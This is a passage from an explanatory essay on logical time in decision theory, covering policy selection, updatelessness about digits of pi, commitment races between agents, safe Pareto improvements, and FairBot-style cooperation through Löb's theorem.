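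In one of Demski's examples, even an agent's earliest stage may be too late. A creator examines the agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it would prefer planting them to never existing. It would have to choose its policy before it knew that it existed. If it starts out with sense data, or with axioms about itself, it never goes through such a stage.

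Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" that gives no insight, though he thinks it handles more problems than any other trick he knows. His results hold only in the limit. The agent also cannot keep thinking about which policy to use after its early stage has chosen one. He is fairly sure that the method fails on Troll Bridge, a problem involving an agent's proofs about itself.

Demski also draws a lesson about logical counterfactuals. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and see what each one gets. An agent inside the problem can recover something like this view only by going back to an early stage of her own reasoning. The answer to what would happen if she chose differently depends on the stage, and Demski sees nothing that singles out one answer as correct. On this view, what counts as an agent's logical future depends on how long she has been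 thinking.

### A coin made of mathematics

Policy selection is a partial form of logical updatelessness. An updateless agent keeps following the policy that looked best before she learned certain facts. In counterfactual mugging, the standard example with an ordinary observation, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses her $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway.

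*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even and pays $10,000 if it is odd, on the same condition as before. An agent who hasn't worked out the digit assigns each parity a 50% probability, so a policy of paying still looks worth $4,950. But if the digit is even, it is even in every possible world, so the agent never had a chance of getting the $10,000.

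There is still an argument for paying. Suppose an agent who cannot compute the digit has to write a program that can, and the program will face Omega on her behalf. Writing one that pays when asked amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Anyone willing to bet on digits of pi should accept, so she writes a program that pays even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. An agent who expects to become better at arithmetic herself is in much the same position. Policy selection leads her to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the market at stage f(n).

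Garrabrant considers updatelessness about logic much harder than updatelessness about observations. In the models where updatelessness is well defined, the agent knows all of logic from the start and later learns only from observations. She can write down in advance what to do after each observation, and her later selves look up the answer. When she is also learning logic, her later selves are cleverer than the one who makes the plan. She cannot prepare a response to every theorem they might prove, so she has to hand control to a program more powerful than she is, which she does not understand. Garrabrant therefore treats this as a problem of delegation, like directing an AI more capable than oneself. A stable agent would need a single centre of control that is simple enough for her to understand at the beginning and is still in charge at the end. In policy selection, the market at stage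 f(n) serves as this centre.

The mathematical version of the problem may not be well defined. To find out whether the agent would have paid, Omega has to imagine that the digit is different, and the agent may be able to compute its real value. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, written after a discussion with Demski, considers a distant binary digit. If the digit is 1, Omega pays $2 to an agent who would have paid $1 had it been 0. If the digit is 0, Omega asks for the $1. An agent who knows that the digit is 1 can adopt a policy of paying whenever it is 0. This earns her $2 and costs her nothing, because she is sure she will never have to pay. If she knows that the digit is 0, she refuses and loses nothing. Compared with an agent who commits to paying without knowing the digit, she does equally well when it is 1 and saves $1 when it is 0.

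One might object that in the world Omega imagines, the agent's own calculation of the digit would come out differently too. According to the post, this is hard to arrange for a logical inductor, because its traders compute such digits in many ways, some encrypted and some with checks against tampering. Omega might alter only the obvious calculations, which could affect one agent's traders and miss another's. Two agents who know the same digit and would do the same things could then get different amounts. The post concludes that the problem is unfair, since the payoff depends on how an agent calculates rather than on what she does.

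Omega could instead run the agent's code on the input "the digit is even", whether or not this is true, much as the predictor with transparent boxes uses the input "two full boxes". But an agent who can check the digit will notice when the input is false and conclude that she is in Omega's simulation. She can pay there and refuse in reality. She gains by influencing the computation that Omega runs, without having to care about what happens in impossible worlds.

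### What to learn before choosing a policy

An agent can gain by learning some facts before she settles on a policy. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives an example with two bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. Omega bases the mugging on the second bit, with the same stakes of $2 and $1, and lets the agent look at the first bit beforehand. If she always pays, she averages ½ × $2 − ½ × $1, or 50 cents. If she looks and agrees to pay only when the first bit is 1, she averages $1.25 in that case and nothing otherwise, or 62.5 cents overall.

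This works only if Omega holds the first bit fixed when imagining a different second bit. If Omega changes the first bit as well, the agent should choose her policy without looking. The post generalises the example by proving that information never lowers the expected payoff if the predictor holds that information fixed when asking what the agent would have done. So an agent should learn everything the predictor holds fixed, and choose her policy before learning anything the predictor varies. In Agent Simulates Predictor, she can safely study digits of pi, but she should settle her policy before she computes the forecast.

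That seems the best general answer to when an agent should be early and when late. But it is hard to apply, because the agent has to know what the predictor holds fixed, and she may learn the forecast while working this out. The proof also uses ordinary probability theory, so it does not strictly cover an agent who is still learning mathematics.

### Chicken and the advantage of going first

A rival has her own interests and may try to settle her plans before the agent does. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses a game of chicken as its standard example. If neither driver swerves, they crash and each loses 10. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other loses nothing. The table adds a loss of 0.5 each if both swerve, although any loss between 0 and 1 would work. It lists Alice's payoff first.

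| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Alice drives on | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose Bob decides after learning what Alice has chosen. If she drives on, he can lose 1 by swerving or 10 by crashing, so he swerves. If she swerves, he drives on. Alice therefore drives on and loses nothing, while Bob loses 1. If Alice decides after Bob, the payoffs are reversed. Each driver wants to decide first and have the other respond. Deciding first gives no advantage if the other driver never learns of the decision or ignores it.

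In other games it is better to be later, as it was for Scriven's avoider and for the players who each showed one side of a coin. Two drivers who have to pick the same side of the road don't care who decides first, as long as one can respond to the other. A player benefits from being earlier when her rival's best reply suits her, and from being later when she needs to fit her choice to her rival's.

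### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when both players understand the advantage of going first. It considers agents Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, who choose solely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless she has a reputation to protect. In the game of chicken, she wins if she is the first to throw her steering wheel out the window, and she swerves if she sees her opponent do it first. The same reasoning applies to dividing a pie or choosing among several equilibria, so consequentialists want to commit as soon as possible.

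Kokotajlo adds that "first" and "later" do not refer to clock time here. Each agent has her own timeline of learning about the others, and at any point on it she yields to the commitments she has learned about so far. Suppose Bob throws out his steering wheel a year after Alice makes up her mind. If Alice worked out before deciding that he would do this, his commitment comes before her decision in logical time.

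This gives both of them a reason to stop thinking. A player who considers what her opponent is likely to do is roughly simulating him, and she may discover that he is committed. She could avoid this by committing before she gets that far. Becoming updateless has the same effect, because it amounts to making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is worst when other agents can follow one's reasoning and act on it, since bluffing is then impossible.

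If both players commit without knowing that the other has, the result is a disaster. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability q that Bob has already committed to driving on, and that otherwise he will learn of her commitment and swerve. If she commits, she expects to lose 10q. If she waits, he drives on and she loses 1. She therefore does better to commit whenever q is below 10%. If Bob thinks the same about Alice, both commit and both lose 10, because each calculated correctly from a mistaken judgment of the other.

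Well-meant commitments can have the same effect. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that alter their own code so that they will resist and punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. In some disputes these rules recommend different divisions, so each system sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and neither can back down.

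One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that they have a motive to think longer, but also a motive to commit, which leads them to act sooner than they otherwise should, when they understand less. Another objection is that people rarely ruin each other in this way. He answers that people also find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a program could do so by changing its code. He wasn't certain that the problem was big, and described his claims as strong but weakly held.

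### Would updateless agents avoid the race?

Some people expect updateless agents to be immune to commitment races. An updateless agent decides in advance how she will respond to information, so she has no reason to avoid it. If a discovery would only make her easier to exploit, her policy can be to act as though she had not made it. Learning more therefore never makes her worse off, judged by the beliefs she held when she chose her policy.

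This is correct, but the outcome then depends on those beliefs. If Alice's early beliefs give Bob only a 5% chance of being committed, her updateless policy is to drive on whatever he does. If Bob has similar beliefs about her, neither changes course on seeing the other approach, and they crash just as two agents who were afraid to think would. Learning everything and then deciding what to use does not help. If Alice's decision about what to use depends on what she has learned about Bob, he can exploit that dependence, and if it does not, she is updateless and has the same problem as before.

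In the discussion of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, one reader suggested adding levels, so that a market at stage f(f(n)) would decide how to use the market at stage f(n). Another replied that each extra level gives more protection against harmful knowledge but leaves the first decision to a market that has learned less. This commenter called the general problem "fundamentally unsolvable", because a market at too early a stage has by definition learned too little, and one at too late a stage has learned too much. That seems right about agents with arbitrary beliefs, but it doesn't show that agents would often face the problem if their beliefs come from a shared world and they can recognise some subjects as safe to study. An agent might learn a good deal of mathematics before considering what any particular rival will do, though she would learn something about how rivals behave even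 from general game theory.

A simpler suggestion is to be updateless about observations but to update freely on calculations. An agent who follows this rule has no reason to avoid thinking, and she can still do well in Newcomb-like problems that depend on ordinary observations. But she loses money to Omega when the coin is a digit of pi. More seriously, a rival who doesn't follow the rule can commit early and rely on her to work out that it has committed, and then yield.

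Alice could also sometimes refuse to yield after Bob commits to driving on. Suppose the two drivers could have let a fair coin decide who swerves, so that each would lose 0.5 on average. If Alice drives on with a probability of 6% after Bob commits, Bob expects to lose 0.6, so he would have done better to accept the coin. Her own expected loss rises from 1 to 1.54. Her policy deters Bob only if he takes it into account before committing. If he does not, or if he has a similar policy of punishing people who fail to yield, she takes on the extra expected loss without deterring him.

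### Policies that can change

An agent who commits early may not have thought of everything that matters. Macé and colleagues examine this in a game of chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first but foresees her policy. Alice adopts the policy of driving on whatever the predictor does, because a normal predictor will then swerve and she loses nothing. Then she sees the predictor drive on, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy" and drive on regardless.

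A closed-minded agent keeps to her policy and crashes. Macé and colleagues propose an open-minded kind of updatelessness, in which Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them. If that probability is p, her expected loss from driving on in every case is 10p. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor drives on, she loses 1 with either kind of predictor, because a normal one foresees her policy and drives on, as a crazy one does. She should therefore swerve if p is more than 10%. For example, if she thinks p should have been 50%, she loses 5 on average by driving on and only 1 by swerving.

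This lets Alice correct an oversight, but it also lets a normal predictor exploit her. The predictor can foresee that if it drives on, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve. So it drives on deliberately, and she loses 1 where a closed-minded agent would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot in general both follow the policy that is best by its improved view of the starting point and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer to follow that policy and accept some exploitation.

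Their preference is reasonable, since the alternative is to keep crashing into crazy predictors. But while the proposal makes early commitments less dangerous, it doesn't remove the incentive to make them. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded, for instance if others find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate. They also leave aside updatelessness about logic, the kind that matters most for logical time. In May 2026, Demski still described the approach in *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, on LessWrong, as an attempt to combine the advantages of updating and not updating by allowing some changes in probability.

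### Is there really a hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that agents don't need to rush. An agent can think for as long as she likes, provided that she commits before she simulates her rival and learns what he has committed to. Her rival then gains nothing by being quick, because she cannot yield to a commitment she has not seen. The post's only other limit is that she should not think for so long that nobody has the computing power to simulate her.

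Both sides might still demand too much, and the post proposes commitments that limit the damage. Suppose two agents divide a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which her own share falls short of 51%. They start with 50% each and cut each other to 49%. Both are now two points short, so each destroys another point of the other's share, which leaves both three points short, and so on. The shares settle at 47% each, so each side loses three points when their demands overlap by two.

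The further punishment deters greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70%, hoping to meet somebody who asks for only 30%, and would still keep 49% if her rival demanded 51%. But the punishment also wastes much of what is being divided when the demands add up to well over 100%. If both sides demand 60%, each ends up with 20%, and if both demand two thirds, nothing is left. The scheme therefore relies on agents guessing each other's demands closely, which superintelligent agents should be able to do, according to the post.

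The post's author has since qualified the argument twice. On 13 April, the author gave the solution only a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine her rival accurately before she has committed. On 16 April, the author conceded a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent may benefit from adding an exception to her commitment, under which she yields to anybody who became immovable before learning of that exception. The exception never encourages anyone to become immovable to exploit it, and it saves her from some crashes. But if enough agents add it, those who commit early without understanding why do best, and the race may start again. The author now claims only that the scheme stops a small overlap from turning into a disaster, which is useful but much weaker than the claim in the title.

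### Making a clash cheaper

Another approach is to accept that agents may make incompatible commitments and try to reduce the harm. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment. The Center wants such systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

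In one example, both sides make the demands they would have made anyway, but agree that if bargaining fails they will simulate a war and honour its outcome instead of fighting. They don't have to agree on what is fair, and neither gives up bargaining power. In another example, an agent gives its successor a surrogate goal, a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. Other agents then direct their threats at the surrogate goal, so carrying out a threat does less harm to what the first agent cared about.

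These changes have their own timing problem. An agent who knows that failure will do little harm may demand more, so her rival will take part only if he is sure that the change has not raised her demands. He would be satisfied, for example, if she demanded exactly what she would have demanded had he refused. To check this, he has to verify what her program would have done in a situation that never arose. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An early AI system, or the people in charge of it, could therefore rule them out by committing to something cruder first.

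The Center cites results from 2024 on when each agent would individually prefer to take part, but these assume that the agents choose their commitments independently. It is an open question what happens when one agent can commit first and announce it, as in a commitment race. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds, but the Center has not yet checked this carefully. This remedy requires the least of the agents, since they can remain greedy and disagree about fairness, but it only limits the damage from a race and does not prevent one.

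### Does anybody need a shared order?

A commitment race can happen even if the players share no order. Alice may or may not work out Bob's commitment before she makes her own, and likewise for Bob. If both commit before working out the other's commitment, each is first on their own timeline, and they crash. A shared order would prevent this, because the second player would know they were second and swerve. But it would be unfair to that player unless something like a coin toss decided who went first.

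Policy selection only requires comparing two programs with each other, not ranking either against the rest of mathematics. The predictor must have enough computing power to work out which policy the agent adopts, and the agent must adopt it before computing the forecast. The existing results on safe Pareto improvements require even less, because they assume that neither agent's choice of commitment influences the other's. In Garrabrant's terms, the two choices are space-like separated.

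## How can two programs each act on a proof about the other?

In a commitment race, two drivers crash because each commits without knowing what the other has done. Programs in an open-source game can read each other's code, but two programs that simply run each other, like two copies of Mirror, never return an answer. A program can instead look for a proof of what its opponent will do. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs of this kind. The simplest is FairBot:

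```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
    otherwise:
        return "defect"
```

PA is again Peano arithmetic. If PA proves nothing false, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. FairBot searches proofs of every length, so no computer could finish the search, but a version that limits proof length behaves in much the same way.

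Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This is hard to guess from the program alone. If both cooperate, each could have found a proof that the other does, but if both defect, there was no proof to find. Most people expect each program to wait for the other until both searches run out and both defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about the version with a limit, and none of them at first gave the right answer for a valid reason.

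### Löb's theorem

The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "PA proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

PA proves □φ → φ only for statements φ that it already proves. This may be surprising, since □φ → φ says only that φ is true if PA proves it. In Critch's example, if PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true", then PA would also prove the hypothesis itself, and would therefore prove a false statement if the hypothesis is false.

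Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Then adding "not φ" to PA as an axiom gives a consistent system. This system proves that φ is false and therefore, by □φ → φ, that PA has no proof of φ. A contradiction in the new system would amount to a PA proof of φ, so the new system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do that, so PA must prove φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's theorem is in turn the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction.

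Now take two FairBots, which may have different code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". PA can read the following off their code and then apply Löb's theorem:

1. □B → A and □A → B, because each program cooperates if it finds its proof.
2. □(A and B) → □A and □B, because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from the first two lines.
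4. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves that both programs cooperate, both searches succeed and both programs do cooperate. The argument uses only what each program does when it finds a proof, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues show that they can even use different axioms.

### A ladder of levels

Löb's theorem gives the answer but does little to explain how two programs that seem to wait for each other ever get started. Logicians can also work out such matches using levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, a program either cooperates or defects, and "PA proves X" is true at a level if X is true at every lower level. Since there are no levels below 0, "PA proves X" is true at level 0 for every X, even a contradiction.

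*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) describes two more programs. RaifBot, a reversed FairBot, defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. ContrarianBot defects if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. The table shows four matches, step by step up the ladder.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | All higher levels |
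|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against itself | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| FairBot against a program that always defects | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| RaifBot against itself | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| ContrarianBot against itself | defects | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

At level 0, every program does what it would do on finding a proof, so FairBot cooperates even with a program that always defects. At level 1, FairBot's search succeeds if its opponent cooperated at level 0. Two FairBots therefore keep cooperating, while a FairBot facing the constant defector defects from then on. ContrarianBot, playing a copy of itself, defects at level 0. At level 1 it looks for cooperation at level 0, finds defection and cooperates. At level 2 it would defect only if its copy had cooperated at both lower levels. Because the copy defected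 at level 0, ContrarianBot never defects again.

A reader commenting on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes this as a conversation over several days, in which every "provable" refers to earlier days and everything counts as true at the beginning of time. The reader credits Sam Eisenstat with the name "discursive time" for this dimension, along which programs can respond to each other without a physical clock.

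### Why the settled move is the real one

The lower levels describe arithmetic as it would be if certain axiom systems were inconsistent. At level 0, PA proves a contradiction. At level 1, PA is consistent but the stronger system PA + Con(PA) proves a contradiction. At level 2, both of these are consistent but the next stronger system is not, and so on. As far as anyone knows, all these systems are consistent, so real arithmetic lies above every numbered level. The description of a match contains only finitely many nested "provable"s, so each program's move stops changing at some level, and that final move is the one the program actually makes.

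For example, "FairBot cooperates with the constant defector" is true only at level 0. Arbital's *Modal combat* shows that this statement is equivalent to "PA proves a contradiction", which is false if PA is consistent. "ContrarianBot cooperates with itself" is false at level 0 and true at every other level, so it is equivalent to "PA is consistent".

PA proves a statement about such matches exactly when the statement holds at every level of the ladder. It therefore proves that two FairBots cooperate. ContrarianBot also cooperates with itself, but PA doesn't prove this, because if it did, ContrarianBot would find the proof and defect. PA + Con(PA) rules out level 0, so it proves the statements that hold from level 1 up, including that ContrarianBot cooperates with itself.

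### One answer instead of two

The rule for two copies of Mirror, A ↔ B, has two consistent answers because it requires only that the moves match. The rule for two FairBots, A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, has only one.

This is a case of the fixed-point theorem of provability logic. If we define a sentence p by p ↔ F(p), and p appears in F(p) only inside "PA proves …", then a solution exists, and PA proves that any two solutions are equivalent. *A primer on provability logic* explains that this also holds for several sentences defined in terms of one another, and that a computer program can find the solution. The ladder shows why the theorem is true. Every "provable" refers only to lower levels, so we can work out all the moves at level 0, then all those at level 1, and so on, with no choice at any step. Mirror's rule never refers to a lower level, so nothing rules out either answer.

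Barasz and colleagues note that FairBot's test for cooperation determines which of its two consistent outcomes occurs. RaifBot tests for defection instead, which leads to the other outcome. A programmer might choose RaifBot to give opponents the benefit of the doubt, but two RaifBots always defect against each other. In GroundedFairBot, the default move determined the outcome in the same way. StrivingForLegibility concludes that a system for predicting other programs needs its user's ranking of the outcomes for cases where several predictions would each come true if believed.

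Even when there is only one answer, it can be a bad one. If FairBot plays RaifBot, then at level 0 FairBot cooperates and RaifBot defects. At level 1, each fails to find its proof, so FairBot defects and RaifBot cooperates, and they keep these moves at every higher level. RaifBot therefore gets nothing. Each program was supposed to match its opponent, but in the only answer they don't match. Two drivers who have to pick the same side of the road would fail in the same way if one drove on the right only after proving that the other would, and the other drove on the left only after proving that the first would. Barasz and colleagues list such games as an open problem. Proof search determines what given programs do, but the programmers still have to coordinate on which programs to write.

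### Other wordings of fairness

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation that doesn't need Löb's theorem. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains it for a group of people. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Payor's lemma is:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The condition describes a group whose members cooperate once they have verified that verified cooperation would lead to actual cooperation. The proof of the lemma starts from the fact that x implies □x → x. So if PA proves x, it also proves □x → x, and the group's rule then gives x. This shows that □x → x holds for the group, and since PA can prove this, the rule gives x without assuming that PA proves x.

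*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* builds a FairBot on this pattern. It cooperates if PA proves that a proof of its own cooperation would make its opponent cooperate. The post favors this version because its proof involves only two levels of imagined reasoning, "I imagine you imagining me", whereas the same method took four for the original FairBot. *Is there only one FairBot?* shows that Payor's condition is equivalent to the original one, as is a third definition that Slepnev gave, so the versions differ only in how easily a person can follow the reasoning.

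### Settling early and settling late

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gives up the extra $1,000 it could get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA + Con(PA) proves that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second proof rules out opponents that always cooperate.

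PrudentBot needs the stronger axioms because FairBot cooperates with the constant defector at level 0. PA cannot rule out that level, so it never proves that FairBot defects against the constant defector. PA + Con(PA) rules out level 0, and FairBot defects at every other level, so it proves this. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot, and it also cooperates with itself.

A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* found a program that fails this check by a single level. It cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Like FairBot, it cooperates with itself and no opponent can exploit it. But against a constant defector, it cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects from level 2 on. PrudentBot's check includes level 1, where the program still cooperates, so PrudentBot defects against it.

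Barasz and colleagues also describe WaitFairBot, a program that waits longer and has a version for every number K. It defects at every level up to K. Above that, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated from level K on. An opponent that cooperates only on a proof of WaitFairBot's cooperation needs axioms strong enough that the early defections don't count. FairBot's axioms are too weak, so WaitFairBot's defection at level 0 makes FairBot defect from level 1 on, and WaitFairBot then defects too. More generally, any program of this kind that defects against a program that always defects will fail to cooperate with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

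The strength of a program's axioms works like a date, as in Demski's two-dimensional picture. Each step up in strength lets the program ignore one more early level, but however strong its axioms are, an opponent may settle later still. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* finds something similar in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. For any finite set of such programs for one player, the other player has a program that beats them all, just as Scriven's predictor and avoider can each outdo the other's method. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, even if the players choose their programs at random.

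### Searches with a limit

A real computer can't search forever, so Critch's version of FairBot, FairBot_k, looks only at proofs of up to k symbols. For this version, Critch's theorem replaces Löb's. Suppose PA proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. Then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. With an efficient way of writing proofs, the limit f(k) only needs to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

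Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot_k cooperates with itself". If a proof of p(k) with at most k symbols exists, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds with f(k) = k. The theorem then implies that FairBot_k cooperates with itself whenever k is large enough. If k is too small for a proof of p(k), both copies defect.

Critch's proof fits within the limit of k symbols because it covers all large values of k at once. Applying it to a particular k mostly means writing that number down, and even 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 digits, so the proof is shorter than the limit once k is large enough. A proof that followed either search step by step wouldn't fit, because a record of a failed search through every proof of up to k symbols would be much longer than k symbols.

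Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits on proof length. Each program must cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, allow longer proofs for longer opponents, and have a high enough limit. According to *Math for AI safety*, Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine. But Barasz and colleagues warn that even the limited searches might take impractically long.

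Critch also uses the limited programs to compare clock time with influence. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. The first finishes its proof before the second prints anything, so the second's output can't affect the first. Under causal decision theory, the second should print "defect" and collect the extra $1,000. Critch replies that no program can do this, because if the second program's code led it to defect, the first would have found no proof and would have defected too.

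A causal decision theorist can accept this if the decision is which program to submit. The programmer's choice of code affects what the other program reads, so she has an ordinary causal reason to submit FairBot. The disagreement is only about what a program should do once its opponent has read its code, much as the disagreement in Newcomb's problem is about what an agent should do once the predictor has left.

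### Does the ladder remove the loop?

On the ladder, the first FairBot's move at level 3 depends only on the second's moves at levels 0, 1 and 2. If we treat a program's moves at different levels as separate items, as we did with calls at different depths in GroundedFairBot, no move comes after itself.

Löb's theorem depends on this arrangement of levels. A contributor to the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* explains that provability logic differs from a weaker logic in ruling out infinite chains of levels. If a level could lie below itself, "true at every lower level" would include that level itself. Two FairBots could then either both cooperate or both defect there, so the second answer would be possible again. Computer scientists use a close relative of Löb's theorem to justify definitions that refer to themselves. In their version, described in nLab's *Löb's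 theorem*, the operator means "later" instead of "provable". Whatever is true now is also true later, but a truth need not be provable, as with ContrarianBot's cooperation with itself.

FairBot carries out a single proof search, so the levels are not stages in its run, whereas GroundedFairBot's simulations do run one inside another. If all the systems involved are consistent, the numbered levels describe situations that don't hold in actual arithmetic, and the programs make only the settled moves. These moves still seem to depend on each other, because replacing either FairBot with a program that always defects changes what the other does.

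Someone who denies the loop can answer that this replacement changes the code, which was there before either search began. Neither program calls the other. The two programs' code determines which proofs exist, and the proofs determine both moves, so a proof would be a common cause of the moves rather than part of a loop. A loop also requires each move to influence which proofs exist, so that if the second FairBot had defected, the first would have found no proof. That is a logical counterfactual, because the second FairBot's code leads it to cooperate.

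The ladder shows that one can solve the loop in order, but it doesn't show that there was no loop. Whether there was one depends on whether a program's output can influence a proof about that output. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the forecast depends on her decision procedure's output has reason to think it can, since a proof of what she will do is one kind of forecast. By that standard, each FairBot's move comes after the other's, which makes a loop. Someone who accepts only the arrows in the call graph finds no loop between two FairBots, but she has to give up this argument for taking one box.

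### Strategic time

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* puts decisions in order by what information is available when each one is made. Two decisions, A and B, can be related in four ways:

- Neither can respond to the other. Game theorists call such moves simultaneous, even if they happen on different days.
- B can respond to A.
- A can respond to B.
- Each can try to respond to the other, which is a strategic time loop.

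The first relation resembles Garrabrant's space-like separation. StrivingForLegibility finds the fourth in open-source games. Programs that simulate each other may run forever in such a loop, while programs that search for proofs at least sometimes find a stable answer. The proof search fails when no stable answer exists, as when a program is written to do the opposite of what an exact copy of itself does. Other methods randomise in such cases.

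StrivingForLegibility models the first three relations with compositional game theory, which builds large games out of small ones and draws them as diagrams. The arrows show how information flows, and the rules for bending them seem designed to prevent strategic time loops. Representing two FairBots requires a separate proof-searching component, which the post calls a logical crystal ball. Each program responds to this component's answer about the other program, not to the other program's output. The diagram therefore has no loop, but only because the component may give no answer, or an answer that doesn't match what the other program does.

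A program that can read another's code can also work out what that code would do in a different game. StrivingForLegibility calls this logical line-of-sight. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program, and then a coin toss decides which of two games the programs play. On heads, they play a Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. On tails, they see each other's code and divide $10,000. Alice's program asks for $5,000 if Bob's program would have cooperated on heads, and for $7,500 if it would have defected. Defecting on heads would gain Bob $1,000 half the time and lose him $2,500 half the time, an average loss of $750, assuming his program accepts the smaller share instead of letting the deal fail.

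On this view, an open-source game comes after other games that the same programs play, including games that never take place. The game on tails comes after the game on heads, even though only one of them is played after the coin flip. This order doesn't loop, because a program's moves on heads and on tails are separate computations, and the move on tails depends on the move on heads but not the reverse. If the programs could read each other's code in both games, each game could come after the other.

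The idea is close to Demski's claim that all games are iterated games in logical time. In reply to a reader, StrivingForLegibility expects a strong correspondence between the stable outcomes of repeated games and the stable outcomes of programs that respond only to each other's predicted moves. Kovarik and colleagues prove such a correspondence for agents who watch simulations of their own game together.

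### Is a Nash equilibrium a loop?

Demski described Nash equilibrium as a loop in which each player comes later than the other. StrivingForLegibility disagrees about ordinary games, in which the players cannot see each other's code. In an equilibrium, each player would keep her choice if she learned the other's, but she need not have made it in response to the other's. For example, two drivers are in equilibrium if both keep to the right because their parents did, even if neither thinks about what the other will do.

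Two FairBots, in contrast, do respond to each other, and they reach mutual cooperation, which is not a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would get $1,000 more by defecting if the other still cooperated, but the other would find no proof of cooperation and would defect too. StrivingForLegibility notes that game theorists already assume players can reason without limit. So if players in a Nash equilibrium already responded to each other's choices in this way, letting them read each other's code would add nothing, but in fact it makes cooperation possible.

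Demski could reply that one player can come after another in two ways. A player in a Nash equilibrium may know her opponent's move but treat it as fixed, while FairBot's move depends on how its opponent's code would respond to it. Players of both kinds predict each other. If each needs the other's choice before she can make her own, the order of their reasoning loops, even though neither can change the other's move. This fairly describes two perfectly rational drivers who meet for the first time, with no custom to follow, and must each pick a side of the road.

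But players can reach an equilibrium without reasoning in this way. Hart and Mas-Colell's players, for example, reach a correlated equilibrium by learning from earlier rounds. In a comment on his own post, Demski adds the example of evolution, in which successful strategies spread by "dumb selection, rather than rational reasoning". He says that this breaks the recursion, and suggests that learning agents may also need some way to break it. The loop is therefore a feature of one explanation of how players reach a Nash equilibrium, not of the equilibrium itself.

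## What happens when a loop has no consistent answer, or a harmful one?

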